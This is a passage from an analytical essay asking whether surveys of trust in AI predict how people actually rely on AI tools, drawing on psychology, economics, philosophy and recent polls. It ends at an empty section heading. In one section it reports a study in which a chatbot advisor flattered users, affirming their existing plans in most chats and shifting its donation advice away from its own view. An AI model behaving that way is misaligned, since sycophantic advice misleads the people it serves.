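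The best reply available to defenders of trust surveys comes from the psychologists whose chain of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour Lee and See borrowed. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) describe attitudes and behaviours by four elements: target, action, context and time. Reviewing earlier research, they found strong relations between attitude and behaviour only where at least the target and action matched.

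| | What the analyst did | Quinnipiac's question | Stack Overflow's 2024 question | A matched question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A market figure from one chatbot | "Information generated by AI" | Output from AI tools | Market figures from this chatbot |
| Action | Pasted it unchecked | None | None | Using a figure unchecked |
| Context | A report due in an hour | None | Development work | A report due in an hour |
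| Time | That afternoon | None | None | This week |

On this view, the analyst's answer to the pollster and her later shortcut don't show that stated trust is useless, because the pollster asked her about something else.

McGrath and colleagues' first two studies fit the reply well. They also measured people's general tendency to trust machines, with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Combined with age, gender and education, this tendency was a statistically significant predictor of intentions for only one of the three systems in each study. Trust in the particular system was a significant predictor for every system. With only about 90 people per system, the studies may have missed a weak relation between the general measure and intentions. Similarly, in research on automation, Lee and See report that when one automatic controller developed a fault, operators lost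 trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently of it.

### How far the reply rescues national polls

This reply explains why a national poll would fail to predict reliance, but it doesn't make the poll a better predictor. Quinnipiac asked about a very broad target and didn't specify an action, so by Ajzen and Fishbein's standard we shouldn't expect the answers to predict whether a given person will follow a given chatbot's advice.

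The evidence on general trust is discouraging too. Lee and See found no reliable relationship between people's general trust and their trust in specific people or organisations. They also describe an experiment in which people filled in a questionnaire about their general complacency towards automation and then monitored an automated system. The people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, and the others caught 18.7%. Anyone using the questionnaire to predict who would over-rely on the system would have been wrong. I wouldn't conclude from one experiment that trusting people are generally more careful, but it should make us wary of treating a general trust score as a measure of risky reliance.

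A defender could answer that a general attitude might still predict general behaviour, such as how much a population uses AI across all tools and tasks. On this view, national polls were never meant to predict what one person does with one figure. Lee and See cite a study in which differences between countries in social trust accounted for more than 64% of the variance in internet adoption. The comparison is apt because both measures are general. But rich countries may well have more of both, and people can use the internet without believing what they find there.

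Averaging over a large sample cancels out many differences between people, such as how busy or sure of themselves they are, but not changes that affect everyone at once. If software companies build AI into programs that people already have open, AI becomes easier for everyone to use, and reliance can rise while trust stays the same or drops. Something like this may have happened in the United States in the year to March 2026, when use of AI grew and trust in its information barely moved. Use isn't the same as reliance, but these figures don't support inferring the trend in reliance from the trend in trust.

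Pollsters could do better by asking narrower questions. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey partly did this by including the stakes and the ease of checking in its answers. A national pollster could pick a few common tasks where mistakes could cause serious harm and, for example, ask users of a particular chatbot whether they would follow its advice about a medicine without checking it elsewhere. I expect the answers would predict behaviour much better than answers to "do you trust AI?" do. But they would cover only that chatbot and that task, and the developer's next update could put them out of date. The closer a question is to the behaviour, the more the answer also depends on people predicting what they will do, and they may well be wrong.

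## The view that only behaviour shows reliance

Sceptics prefer to observe what people do, because even a well-matched survey question asks them to predict their own behaviour. They argue that stated trust depends mainly on what a person thinks of a system, while reliance also depends on how late it is, who else is around to ask and what the boss wants. These circumstances can change while the person's opinion stays the same, so a survey of opinions can miss large changes in reliance.

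Defenders of surveys can accept most of this, since Lee and See's model already includes workload and self-confidence alongside trust. They disagree with the sceptics about how much trust affects reliance once the other causes are accounted for. Its effect often seems small, though sometimes larger than the sceptics allow. Behaviour is also harder to interpret than they suggest.

### Reasons to rely on a system one does not trust

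In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects reliance on AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI's estimate influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew when time was short. Because the experts used the same AI throughout, a sudden rise in their opinion of it is unlikely to explain the increase. In about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

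Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automation when time was critical, so whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance probably depends on the task. Either way, it can change reliance without giving people new information about the system.

Checking also takes time, effort and sometimes money. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes the time and mental effort that people spend comparing AI output with trusted sources, consulting a second model or asking a local expert. If the only good source for the Danish furniture market is a report that costs £500, the analyst may well use the chatbot's figure unchecked. If a free government table has the figure, she may look it up. Her opinion of the chatbot is the same in both cases. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientific programming, cites earlier evidence that people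 rely on AI more when its output is hard to check. In 2026, 48% of developers told Stack Overflow that they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, which more or less acknowledges that their own reliance depends on how easy checking is. A tool that made checking easier would change what they accept without changing their survey answer.

By contrast, the more experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. But people who feel confident about *AI* may rely on it more, even if they trust its competence less. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to read about a fictional city that faced flooding and decide whether to approve a budget recommended by experts. The participants then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. More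 than half of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but were more likely to end up agreeing with it.

This illustrates the sceptics' point, because people more familiar with AI tended to have a lower opinion of the assistant but rely on it more. Both associations were weak, however (standardised coefficients of −0.14 and 0.18), and another result in the study supports the other side. Among people equally familiar with AI, those who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow it (0.21). Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the second decision, so some people may have adjusted their opinion of the assistant to fit what they had just done. To explain the effect of familiarity, they suggest that the more familiar participants may have overrated their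 own ability to judge the assistant's advice, but they did not test this.

Low stakes are probably the most innocent reason to accept an answer one does not trust. Few people would check a chatbot's guess about which actor was in an old film. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) tested whether higher stakes make people more careful. He had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 X-rays. One group read that the disease was mild and stood to lose a bonus of £1.50 for poor accuracy, while the other read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose £4.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each case but, contrary to Johnson's expectation, accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Yet the median trust score on a questionnaire afterwards was 3.38 in both groups.

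So reliance changed, but stated trust apparently did not. With only 24 people in one group and 28 in the other, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in trust. The two groups also rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt different to them. Johnson suggests that people found it hard to check their own judgments and deferred to the AI under pressure. That would fit the longer decision times, but it is a guess.

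### Nobody else to ask

People may also use a system they distrust because the alternatives are unavailable or unpleasant. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students of computer science while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought highly of teaching assistants and instructors but said they avoided asking them because they were afraid of looking incompetent or did not want to be a nuisance. They were sceptical of AI, which they said hallucinated and was bad at mathematics, but they used it a great deal. One said that when stuck at 2 AM, "AI is my only option". Another liked being able to check things "without anyone judging me".

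Pal and colleagues conclude that students' trust depends on how competent they think a source is, while their reliance depends on access, anonymity and embarrassment. This is plausible, and the interviews are good at showing why someone might consult a source they rate lower. They are weak evidence of how common this is, since there were only eight students, all from one field. The students' reliance on AI was also self-reported, so a sceptic who rejects self-reports of trust should be wary of these reports too. Choosing whom to ask is also different from accepting the answer. A student who asks a chatbot at 2 AM and works through its solution line by line may be relying on it appropriately.

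People may use AI because their employer requires it. A developer whose company makes an AI coding assistant compulsory will open it every day whatever she thinks of it, and if managers count accepted suggestions, she has a reason to accept some she would otherwise have rejected. The evidence for this cause is more indirect. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research in legal and organisational settings in which reliance varied more with accountability to other people than with measured trust. They also mention that people may follow the AI so that they can shift blame onto it. Compulsory use doesn't guarantee reliance, though, because the developer can still delete everything the assistant writes.

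### When trust differs and behaviour does not

If trust strongly affected reliance, people with very different levels of trust should behave differently. In two recent studies they did not, but both studies are weaker evidence against trust surveys than they seem.

Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Does Trust Even Matter?*, surveyed 444 people about autonomous vehicles and sorted them into groups with high, moderate and low trust. On average, people trusted human rideshare drivers more than the vehicles. Then 72 of them came to a laboratory and chose between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and one with a human driver. Almost all of them (97%) chose the autonomous vehicle, whatever their trust rating.

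This is strong evidence that distrust does not stop people from choosing an autonomous vehicle once. It is much weaker evidence about whether trust predicts choices in general, because only about two people chose differently, and no survey question could do much to predict which ones. Fink and colleagues point to curiosity and the immediate situation as explanations. Someone who has never been in a self-driving car might pick it for the novelty and reasonably assume that a university would not offer a dangerous ride. A more useful test would be to see which car the same people choose for their hundredth journey to work.

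Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reported a study in which trust differed greatly and real money was at stake. The final sample of 572 people included those who served as advisors. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others had no advisor. Those with an advisor then rated how honest, competent and loyal the advisor was and whether it had consistently given its best answer.

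| | Chatbot advisor | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Advisors who named a sum to donate | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average sum, where the advisor named one | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The gap in trustworthiness was large, at 0.92 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Only 64% of people with a human advisor believed the advisor was human, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive them. The results for trustworthiness and donations were the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it.

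The bigger complication is in the third row. Chatbots and humans suggested almost the same sum, so following either would have led to nearly the same donation. A difference could still have appeared if people had moved further towards the chatbot's suggestion than towards the human's, but it would have been small. If everyone would have given £27 without a suggestion, and people moved halfway towards a chatbot's suggestion but only a quarter of the way towards a human's, the chatbot group would have given about £2.40 more on average. Going by the published figures, the study's margin of error was roughly £3 even after allowing for what people had planned to give, so it could have missed a twofold difference in reliance.

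The chatbot also seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation it suggested little more than a third of that, and it affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of chats, against 47% for human advisors. When an advisor endorses what a person already plans to do, there is no new advice for the person to follow. A better experiment would have both kinds of advisor argue for an unexpected sum, such as £80, and compare how far people moved towards it. Still, this experiment shows that a much higher rating for an advisor doesn't necessarily mean the advisor is changing what people do.

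### The precedent from trust between people

Economists had a similar argument about trust between people about 25 years ago. Since 1972, a large American survey has asked whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Researchers had used the answers to explain economic growth and good government without knowing whether people who gave the trusting answer behaved differently.

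In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) asked Harvard undergraduates whether most people can be trusted and, three to four weeks later, had them play a trust game. The sender received $15 and could pass any part of it to a partner. The experimenters doubled the amount passed, and the partner could return any amount. Students who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference well within chance. Ten of the survey's twelve measures of trusting attitudes had no significant relation to the amount sent. The standard questions better predicted how much students returned as partners, so the questions seemed to measure trustworthiness more than trust.

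Not all of this study's results support the sceptics, however. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more, and questions about strangers predicted behaviour only in pairs who were strangers. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected that, although two successes among twelve measures could also be luck. Past behaviour also predicted the amount sent. An index of how often students lent money, lent possessions or left their door unlocked had a correlation of 0.22 with it, but students reported this behaviour in the same questionnaire. If the result carries over to AI, pollsters might do better to ask people when they last used an AI answer without checking it than to ask how much they trust AI.

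The study was also small, with 96 senders, and 71% of them sent the full $15, which left little variation to explain. The true difference between trusting and cautious students could have been as large as $2. Glaeser and colleagues stress this imprecision in the published paper, but the abstract of an earlier version, *What is Social Capital?*, stated more bluntly that the more trusting people "do not say they are more trusting in surveys".

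The relationship did appear in a larger sample. *Trusting the Trust Game* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve, 2021) used data from 1,052 people, representative of the United Kingdom by age, gender and income, who played a similar game. Answers to nearly the same survey question correlated with the amount sent at 0.12. In the Harvard data, a correlation of that size would have meant a difference of about $1.10, too small for the study to detect. The original finding of no relationship was therefore probably wrong, but the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in behaviour. A question about how much people trust "most people" in general correlated at only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Broader research on cooperation gives somewhat more support for a link between attitude and behaviour. In a meta-analysis of 212 effect sizes,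 Balliet and Van Lange found a positive relation between trust and cooperation.

Behaviour in the trust game can also reflect motives other than trust. In *Understanding Trust* (2013), Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales had 502 business students in Chicago play a version with $50 and state how much they expected to get back. Students who expected more sent more, as did those who were more willing to take risks or more inclined to cooperate in a separate game. The survey question correlated with what people expected of others, which is arguably what trust is. On this account, the survey was a reasonable measure of a belief, while the amount sent also reflected willingness to take risks and some generosity. For small amounts, expectations made no detectable difference, and Sapienza and colleagues think that sending them was closer to charity than to trust.

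### What an observed choice leaves open

Choices about AI are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a researcher with access to the analyst's computer saw her paste the chatbot's figure into her report. The record of her behaviour would be the same whether she trusted the chatbot or already had the same figure in mind. It would also be the same if she had found the figure in two other sources on her phone, which the researcher could not see, or if she did not care because she knew her editor would cut the paragraph.

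The two-step protocol would show whether she already had the figure, but not whether she was indifferent or had checked it elsewhere. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. So someone can reach the right answer independently and still include the AI's bad argument for it in her report.

Records of real conversations with chatbots have similar gaps. They show what users say next, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, but mostly leave out what users believe and later decide. A user who writes "thanks, that's great" may follow the advice, forget it or ask a doctor for a second opinion.

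Reliance is by definition something people do, so only evidence of their behaviour can establish it, but asking them can still be useful. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every time and others never did. Participants' existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, had more effect on whether they checked than anything about the particular answer.

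In this experiment, stated trust helped to explain observed behaviour, which it should not have done if the two were fully separate. The result is also worrying, because people who decide in advance whether to check cannot be responding to signs that an answer is wrong. Trust may have mattered so much because participants were free to act on their opinions. They had no employer's rule to follow and no embarrassing question to put to a colleague, and they could look something up in a few clicks. Opinions could make little difference in the autonomous-vehicle study, where almost everyone wanted the same ride. This suggests that stated trust predicts reliance best where circumstances leave people a real choice. Researchers could test this by measuring trust first and then giving a random half of the participants a tight deadline. If the sceptics are right about the causes, trust should predict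 checking less well in the hurried half.

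## The view that polls record a judgment on companies and society

Defenders and sceptics of trust surveys both ask whether people's answers predict what they will do with an AI tool. On a third view, many of the questions are about companies and society instead. Gallup asks Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures "AI trust" mainly by whether people trust AI brands to do the right thing. Someone can answer "not at all" to both and still follow a chatbot's recipe for dinner. That would not be a failure of prediction, because the questions were about how companies behave.

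How well this view applies depends on each question's wording. It fits Gallup's question well, but it fits Quinnipiac's question about "information generated by AI" much less well because that question doesn't mention companies. Anyone who thinks respondents had companies in mind would need evidence for it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

This view rests on the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She imagines that someone has poisoned food in the local shop. People may have to keep buying food there, and they can, since "we can still rely where we no longer trust". They can count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. To trust the shopkeeper, they must also count on his good will, which here means his wish that customers come to no harm.

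The two attitudes differ in how people can reasonably react when things go wrong. Those we trust can betray us, while those we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. (Reliance in Baier's sense means depending on someone or something to behave in a certain way, which is broader than acting on an AI's output but includes it.)

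Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He sorts theories of trust into three kinds. On "rational" theories, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what we need. "Affective" theories add that the person must act out of good will towards us, and "normative" theories that the person must have a responsibility to us, so that we can blame them if they fail. Ryan thinks AI has neither good will nor responsibility. It meets the conditions of the rational theories, but he thinks these describe only reliance. For example, the female staff of a sexist employer may correctly predict that he will treat them well, because he fears legal sanctions, and still not trust him.

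Ryan does not object to trusting the people behind a system. Users of eBay, he writes, rely on its algorithms to show them related products and trust the company to protect them from scams. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, similarly describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will or commitment. They discuss several ways to find this factor in AI. The most relevant to polls is Sutrop's view that when people speak of trust in AI, they are really speaking of the individuals and institutions that develop and use it. If she is right, a poll about trust in AI measures trust in companies and governments even when its questions mention neither.

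Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the idea that AI itself can be trusted. They argue that things with a function have standards to meet. For example, a heart should pump blood, and a satnav should find an accurate route. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what it is for, in the way its designers intended. They also note that people naturally talk of trusting their own well-maintained car and distrusting the neighbour's old one, so a theory on which nobody can trust a car has to explain why we all mistakenly talk this way.

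Their point about ordinary language is persuasive, and it is the one that matters here, because people answer polls in ordinary language. Many presumably say they trust a chatbot when they mean only that it usually works, whether or not Ryan would call that trust. *Keep Trusting* proposes as a compromise that trust in AI and trust between people are distinct notions with a shared core. If that is right, the word "trust" alone does not show which notion a respondent had in mind.

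Kelp and Simion also warn that people may refuse to rely on AI they do not trust, even where it diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do. But distrust does not always affect behaviour in this way. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed were sceptical of AI but still used it heavily.

### Confidence in companies and governments

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Using AI responsibly could mean not spying on customers or not replacing staff. Over the same year, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Worry about work could explain much of their loss of trust even if they think chatbots are as accurate as before,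 though Gallup did not test this.

Gallup also asked Americans how AI compares with people at various tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI is worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Trust in businesses using AI fell only in the last of those years, and was still higher in 2026 than in 2023. But the share who think AI does more harm than good barely changed, from 40% in 2023 to 39% in 2026.

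In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Yet 49% of adults used chatbots, and 30% of adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it.

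Since 49% and 59% add up to 108%, at least 8% of adults must use chatbots while lacking confidence in the companies. If chatbot use were unrelated to confidence in the companies, the overlap would be about 29%.

For *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, asked people to rate how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes.

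| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were somewhat more likely to believe that AI would make services better and cheaper than to believe that officials would use it fairly and openly. A single question about trust in government AI would have hidden this difference. Thirty-five percent were not confident of any of the six.

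Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the best predictor of optimism. The OECD cautions that "AI" may be a shorthand for many respondents, reflecting media stories or their general trust in government and technology. This is close to Sutrop's view. But general trust in government cannot be the whole explanation, because although people who trust their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, high-trust countries were not consistently more optimistic than others.

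### The partisan reversal

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Democrats and Republicans swapped places between late 2024 and August 2026 in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest. The latest of its surveys had 5,154 respondents, but the researchers did not recruit them at random, so Roser's rule would exclude it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a change in the same direction among a randomly recruited panel.

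| | Democrats, 2024 to 2026 | Republicans, 2024 to 2026 | All adults, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 56% to 44% | 45% to 56% | About 46% both times |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% | 59% both times |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% | 62% to 67% |

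(Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.)

This is hard to explain by a change in accuracy, because Democrats and Republicans can use the same chatbots. If the chatbots had become more or less accurate, both groups' confidence should have moved in the same direction. Ryan quotes Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should converge in their judgments of reliability, but nobody expects them to converge in whom they trust.

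The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used AI many times or almost every day in the previous month, so a difference in use is unlikely to have given the two parties different evidence about it. They might disagree about whether a chatbot's answers on immigration are accurate because they disagree about immigration, but that would not give them different opinions of its recipes.

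The change of president in January 2025 is a better explanation. It would account for the large swing in confidence in the government, and people who associate AI companies with the new administration may well have changed their opinion of the companies too. A Harris poll on company reputations, reported by Axios (2026), gives some support for this. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its scores from the two parties differed by 1 point in 2026. If the parties disagreed about how often chatbots are right, we would expect them to disagree about both companies' chatbots. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because it compares just two companies.

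Gallup found that Republicans were the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. But their trust fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, so they have not warmed to everything connected with AI since the election.

The overall figure in the Rutgers survey stayed at 46% even though large groups changed their minds in opposite directions. Over the same period, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%.

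### Using a tool from a company one distrusts

Suppose the analyst believes that the company behind her chatbot would sell her conversations and would be glad to put her out of work. She asks the chatbot for a spreadsheet formula to convert Danish kroner into euros, tests it on three rows she has worked out by hand, and uses it for the rest. This is consistent, because she distrusts what the company will do with her data and its power, but relies on a formula she has tested. Like Baier's shoppers, she can also count on the company's wish for profit, since it would lose customers if its chatbot got simple formulas wrong.

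Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the Rutgers report, makes the same distinction, saying that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". Some people also have little choice about using AI, since 31% of employed adults in the survey said their job requires it. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI as adults overall (48% compared with 50%).

The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 shows where users and non-users differ in their judgments of what AI will do over the next ten years.

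| Expect a negative effect on | Never used AI in the past month | Used it up to a few times | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |

Heavy users are as pessimistic about privacy and jobs as people who never use AI, so people evidently do not have to approve of what companies and employers will do with AI before they use it themselves. Heavy users are much less pessimistic than non-users about education, where their own experience of learning from a chatbot is more relevant. They are also less pessimistic about the country as a whole, so general opinions of AI are related to use of it, though either could be influencing the other. The third view is strongest for specific judgments about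 conduct and weaker for the broad question of whether AI is good or bad.

### When motives affect warrant

The analyst could ignore the company's motives because she could test the formula. She could not ignore them if she asked the same chatbot which savings account to open. To check its answer, she would have to compare dozens of accounts, and she might never learn that a better one existed.

Suppose the chatbot names the best account 95% of the time if the company has not interfered with the recommendations, but only 60% of the time if the company secretly favours banks that pay it a commission. Someone who is 90% sure that the company is honest should expect the recommendation to be right 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%). Someone who is only 30% sure should expect 70.5%, even though both have seen the same answer. Distrust of the company gives the second person a good reason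 to check more, because the company's honesty affects how reliable the tool is for this task.

A company's purposes matter even when the company is honest. Kelp and Simion discuss an objection about YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. The system could do this very well while spreading conspiracy theories. They reply that it would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories. Their reply is consistent, but a viewer who wants to learn about vaccines needs to know which of these the company built the system to do.

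Beliefs about motives also affect what people accept. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how far people agreed with misconceptions after some of them had been led to see a chatbot as politically biased. The chatbot was less persuasive when people saw it as biased. Such suspicion may or may not be warranted, but if a chatbot is correcting a real misconception, people who dismiss the correction because they suspect its politics are under-relying on it.

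*Before and beyond trust* argues that in medicine, people avoid depending, if they can, on anyone whose trustworthiness they doubt. Irlenbusch lists distrust of institutions among the reasons people underuse AI that would benefit them. So a survey answer about trust in a company can sometimes help predict reliance on its tools, particularly where people cannot see the tools' errors themselves. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people how far they trust a company and whether they would follow its chatbot's advice on several tasks. The two answers should correlate more strongly for choosing a pension than for writing a spreadsheet formula, which the user can quickly test.

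## How closely stated trust and reliance go together

People who report more trust in an AI system tend to rely on it more, but the relationship is weak to moderate. In recent experiments that measured both in the same people, most correlations fall between about 0.24 and 0.43. In older research on automation, the average correlation is about 0.15. These figures compare people with one another, so they don't show whether reliance falls in a country when polls find that trust there has fallen over time.

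A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If trust and reliance have a correlation of 0.425, trust accounts for about 18% of the differences in people's reliance (0.425² ≈ 0.18), and the rest comes from other causes, including chance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the probability that the more trusting of two randomly chosen people also relies more is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

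| Correlation | Share of variation accounted for | Chance that the more trusting of two people relies more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.425 | 18% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

### Research on automation

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments on automation and found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low". The dissertation behind the review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), lists 25 correlations from ten papers. They average 0.15 and range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people that also produced a correlation of −0.16, so the extremes mean little.

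The average also combines different kinds of reliance. A person can rely on a warning system by acting on its alarms, or by assuming that all is well when it is silent. In two of the papers, more trusting people were slightly more likely to accept the silence (correlations of 0.13 to 0.20) but not more likely to act on the alarms (−0.22 to −0.03). Averaging these correlations would make trust seem hardly to matter, when it may matter for one behaviour and not the other. The overall average may also be slightly too high, because one paper gave a figure only for its statistically significant relationship.

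### Recent experiments with AI advice

Four recent experiments compared stated trust with reliance on AI advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski et al., 2026) asked people whether they would use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) had people predict which university students would drop out. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed et al., 2026) described a patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or no care. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) tested dermatologists on images of skin lesions.

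| Study | People | Trust measure | Reliance measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 208 | Ten statements about the system | Share of eight AI verdicts used | 0.425 |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 whose first answer differed from the AI's | Statements about the advice they had just read | Whether they switched to the AI's answer | 0.35 |
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 | Questionnaire about the system | Share of 15 AI predictions accepted | 0.25 |
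| Spillner and colleagues | 146 who answered before seeing the AI's prediction | Questionnaire about the system | Share of disagreements in which they switched | 0.25 |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Questionnaire about the system | Weight given to the AI's advice | 0.24 |

(The last figure is the square root of the 5.8% of variance that trust accounted for.)

The highest correlation is also the most doubtful. Four of the ten statements in Warren and colleagues' trust scale are about depending on the AI or acting on what it provides, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), by a coauthor of the study, accordingly renames the scale "subjective reliance". The correlation may therefore be partly between what people said they would do and what they did. Warren and colleagues also report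 negative correlations within each of their three groups of participants. These are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, because the groups barely differed in average trust or in how often they used the AI's verdicts. At least one of the signs is presumably a mistake.

Warren et al., Spillner et al. and Kopka et al. all asked about trust after people had made their decisions, so reliance could have affected trust. Spillner et al. suggest that some people may have trusted the AI because its predictions matched their own. Such matches also raise the share of predictions a person accepts. But when the researchers counted only cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, the correlation between trust and acceptance was still 0.25, with a wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.39).

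Spillner and colleagues did not report a correlation between trust and over-reliance. In their study, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction immediately, but answering first had no overall effect on stated trust. Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust than others but relied on the AI just as much. In Küper and colleagues' study, more trusting dermatologists were more likely both to correct a mistake by following the AI and to abandon a correct diagnosis because of it.

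Kopka and colleagues' study is the most useful for judging polls because it compared specific and general measures of trust in the same people. Switching correlated at 0.35 with trust in the particular advice, 0.24 with the widely used 12-item scale, and 0.07 with a general tendency to trust technology. With 146 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the first two may not really differ, but the first and last probably do. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected this order. A national poll question about "AI" is much less specific than a question about one piece of advice, so 0.35 is probably too high an estimate of how well poll answers predict a particular choice.

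Defenders of trust surveys can fairly object that short experiments measure reliance crudely, which makes any correlation look smaller. Suppose that when an experiment is repeated, people's trust scores correlate at 0.9 across the two runs but their switching rates correlate at only 0.5, because each person disagrees with the AI just a few times. A true correlation of 0.37 between trust and switching would then appear as 0.25 (0.37 × √(0.9 × 0.5)). The real link between trust and a person's usual behaviour may well be stronger than the table shows, but this doesn't help anyone predict what the analyst will do with one market figure, because a single choice remains just as unpredictable.

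### Trust and checking

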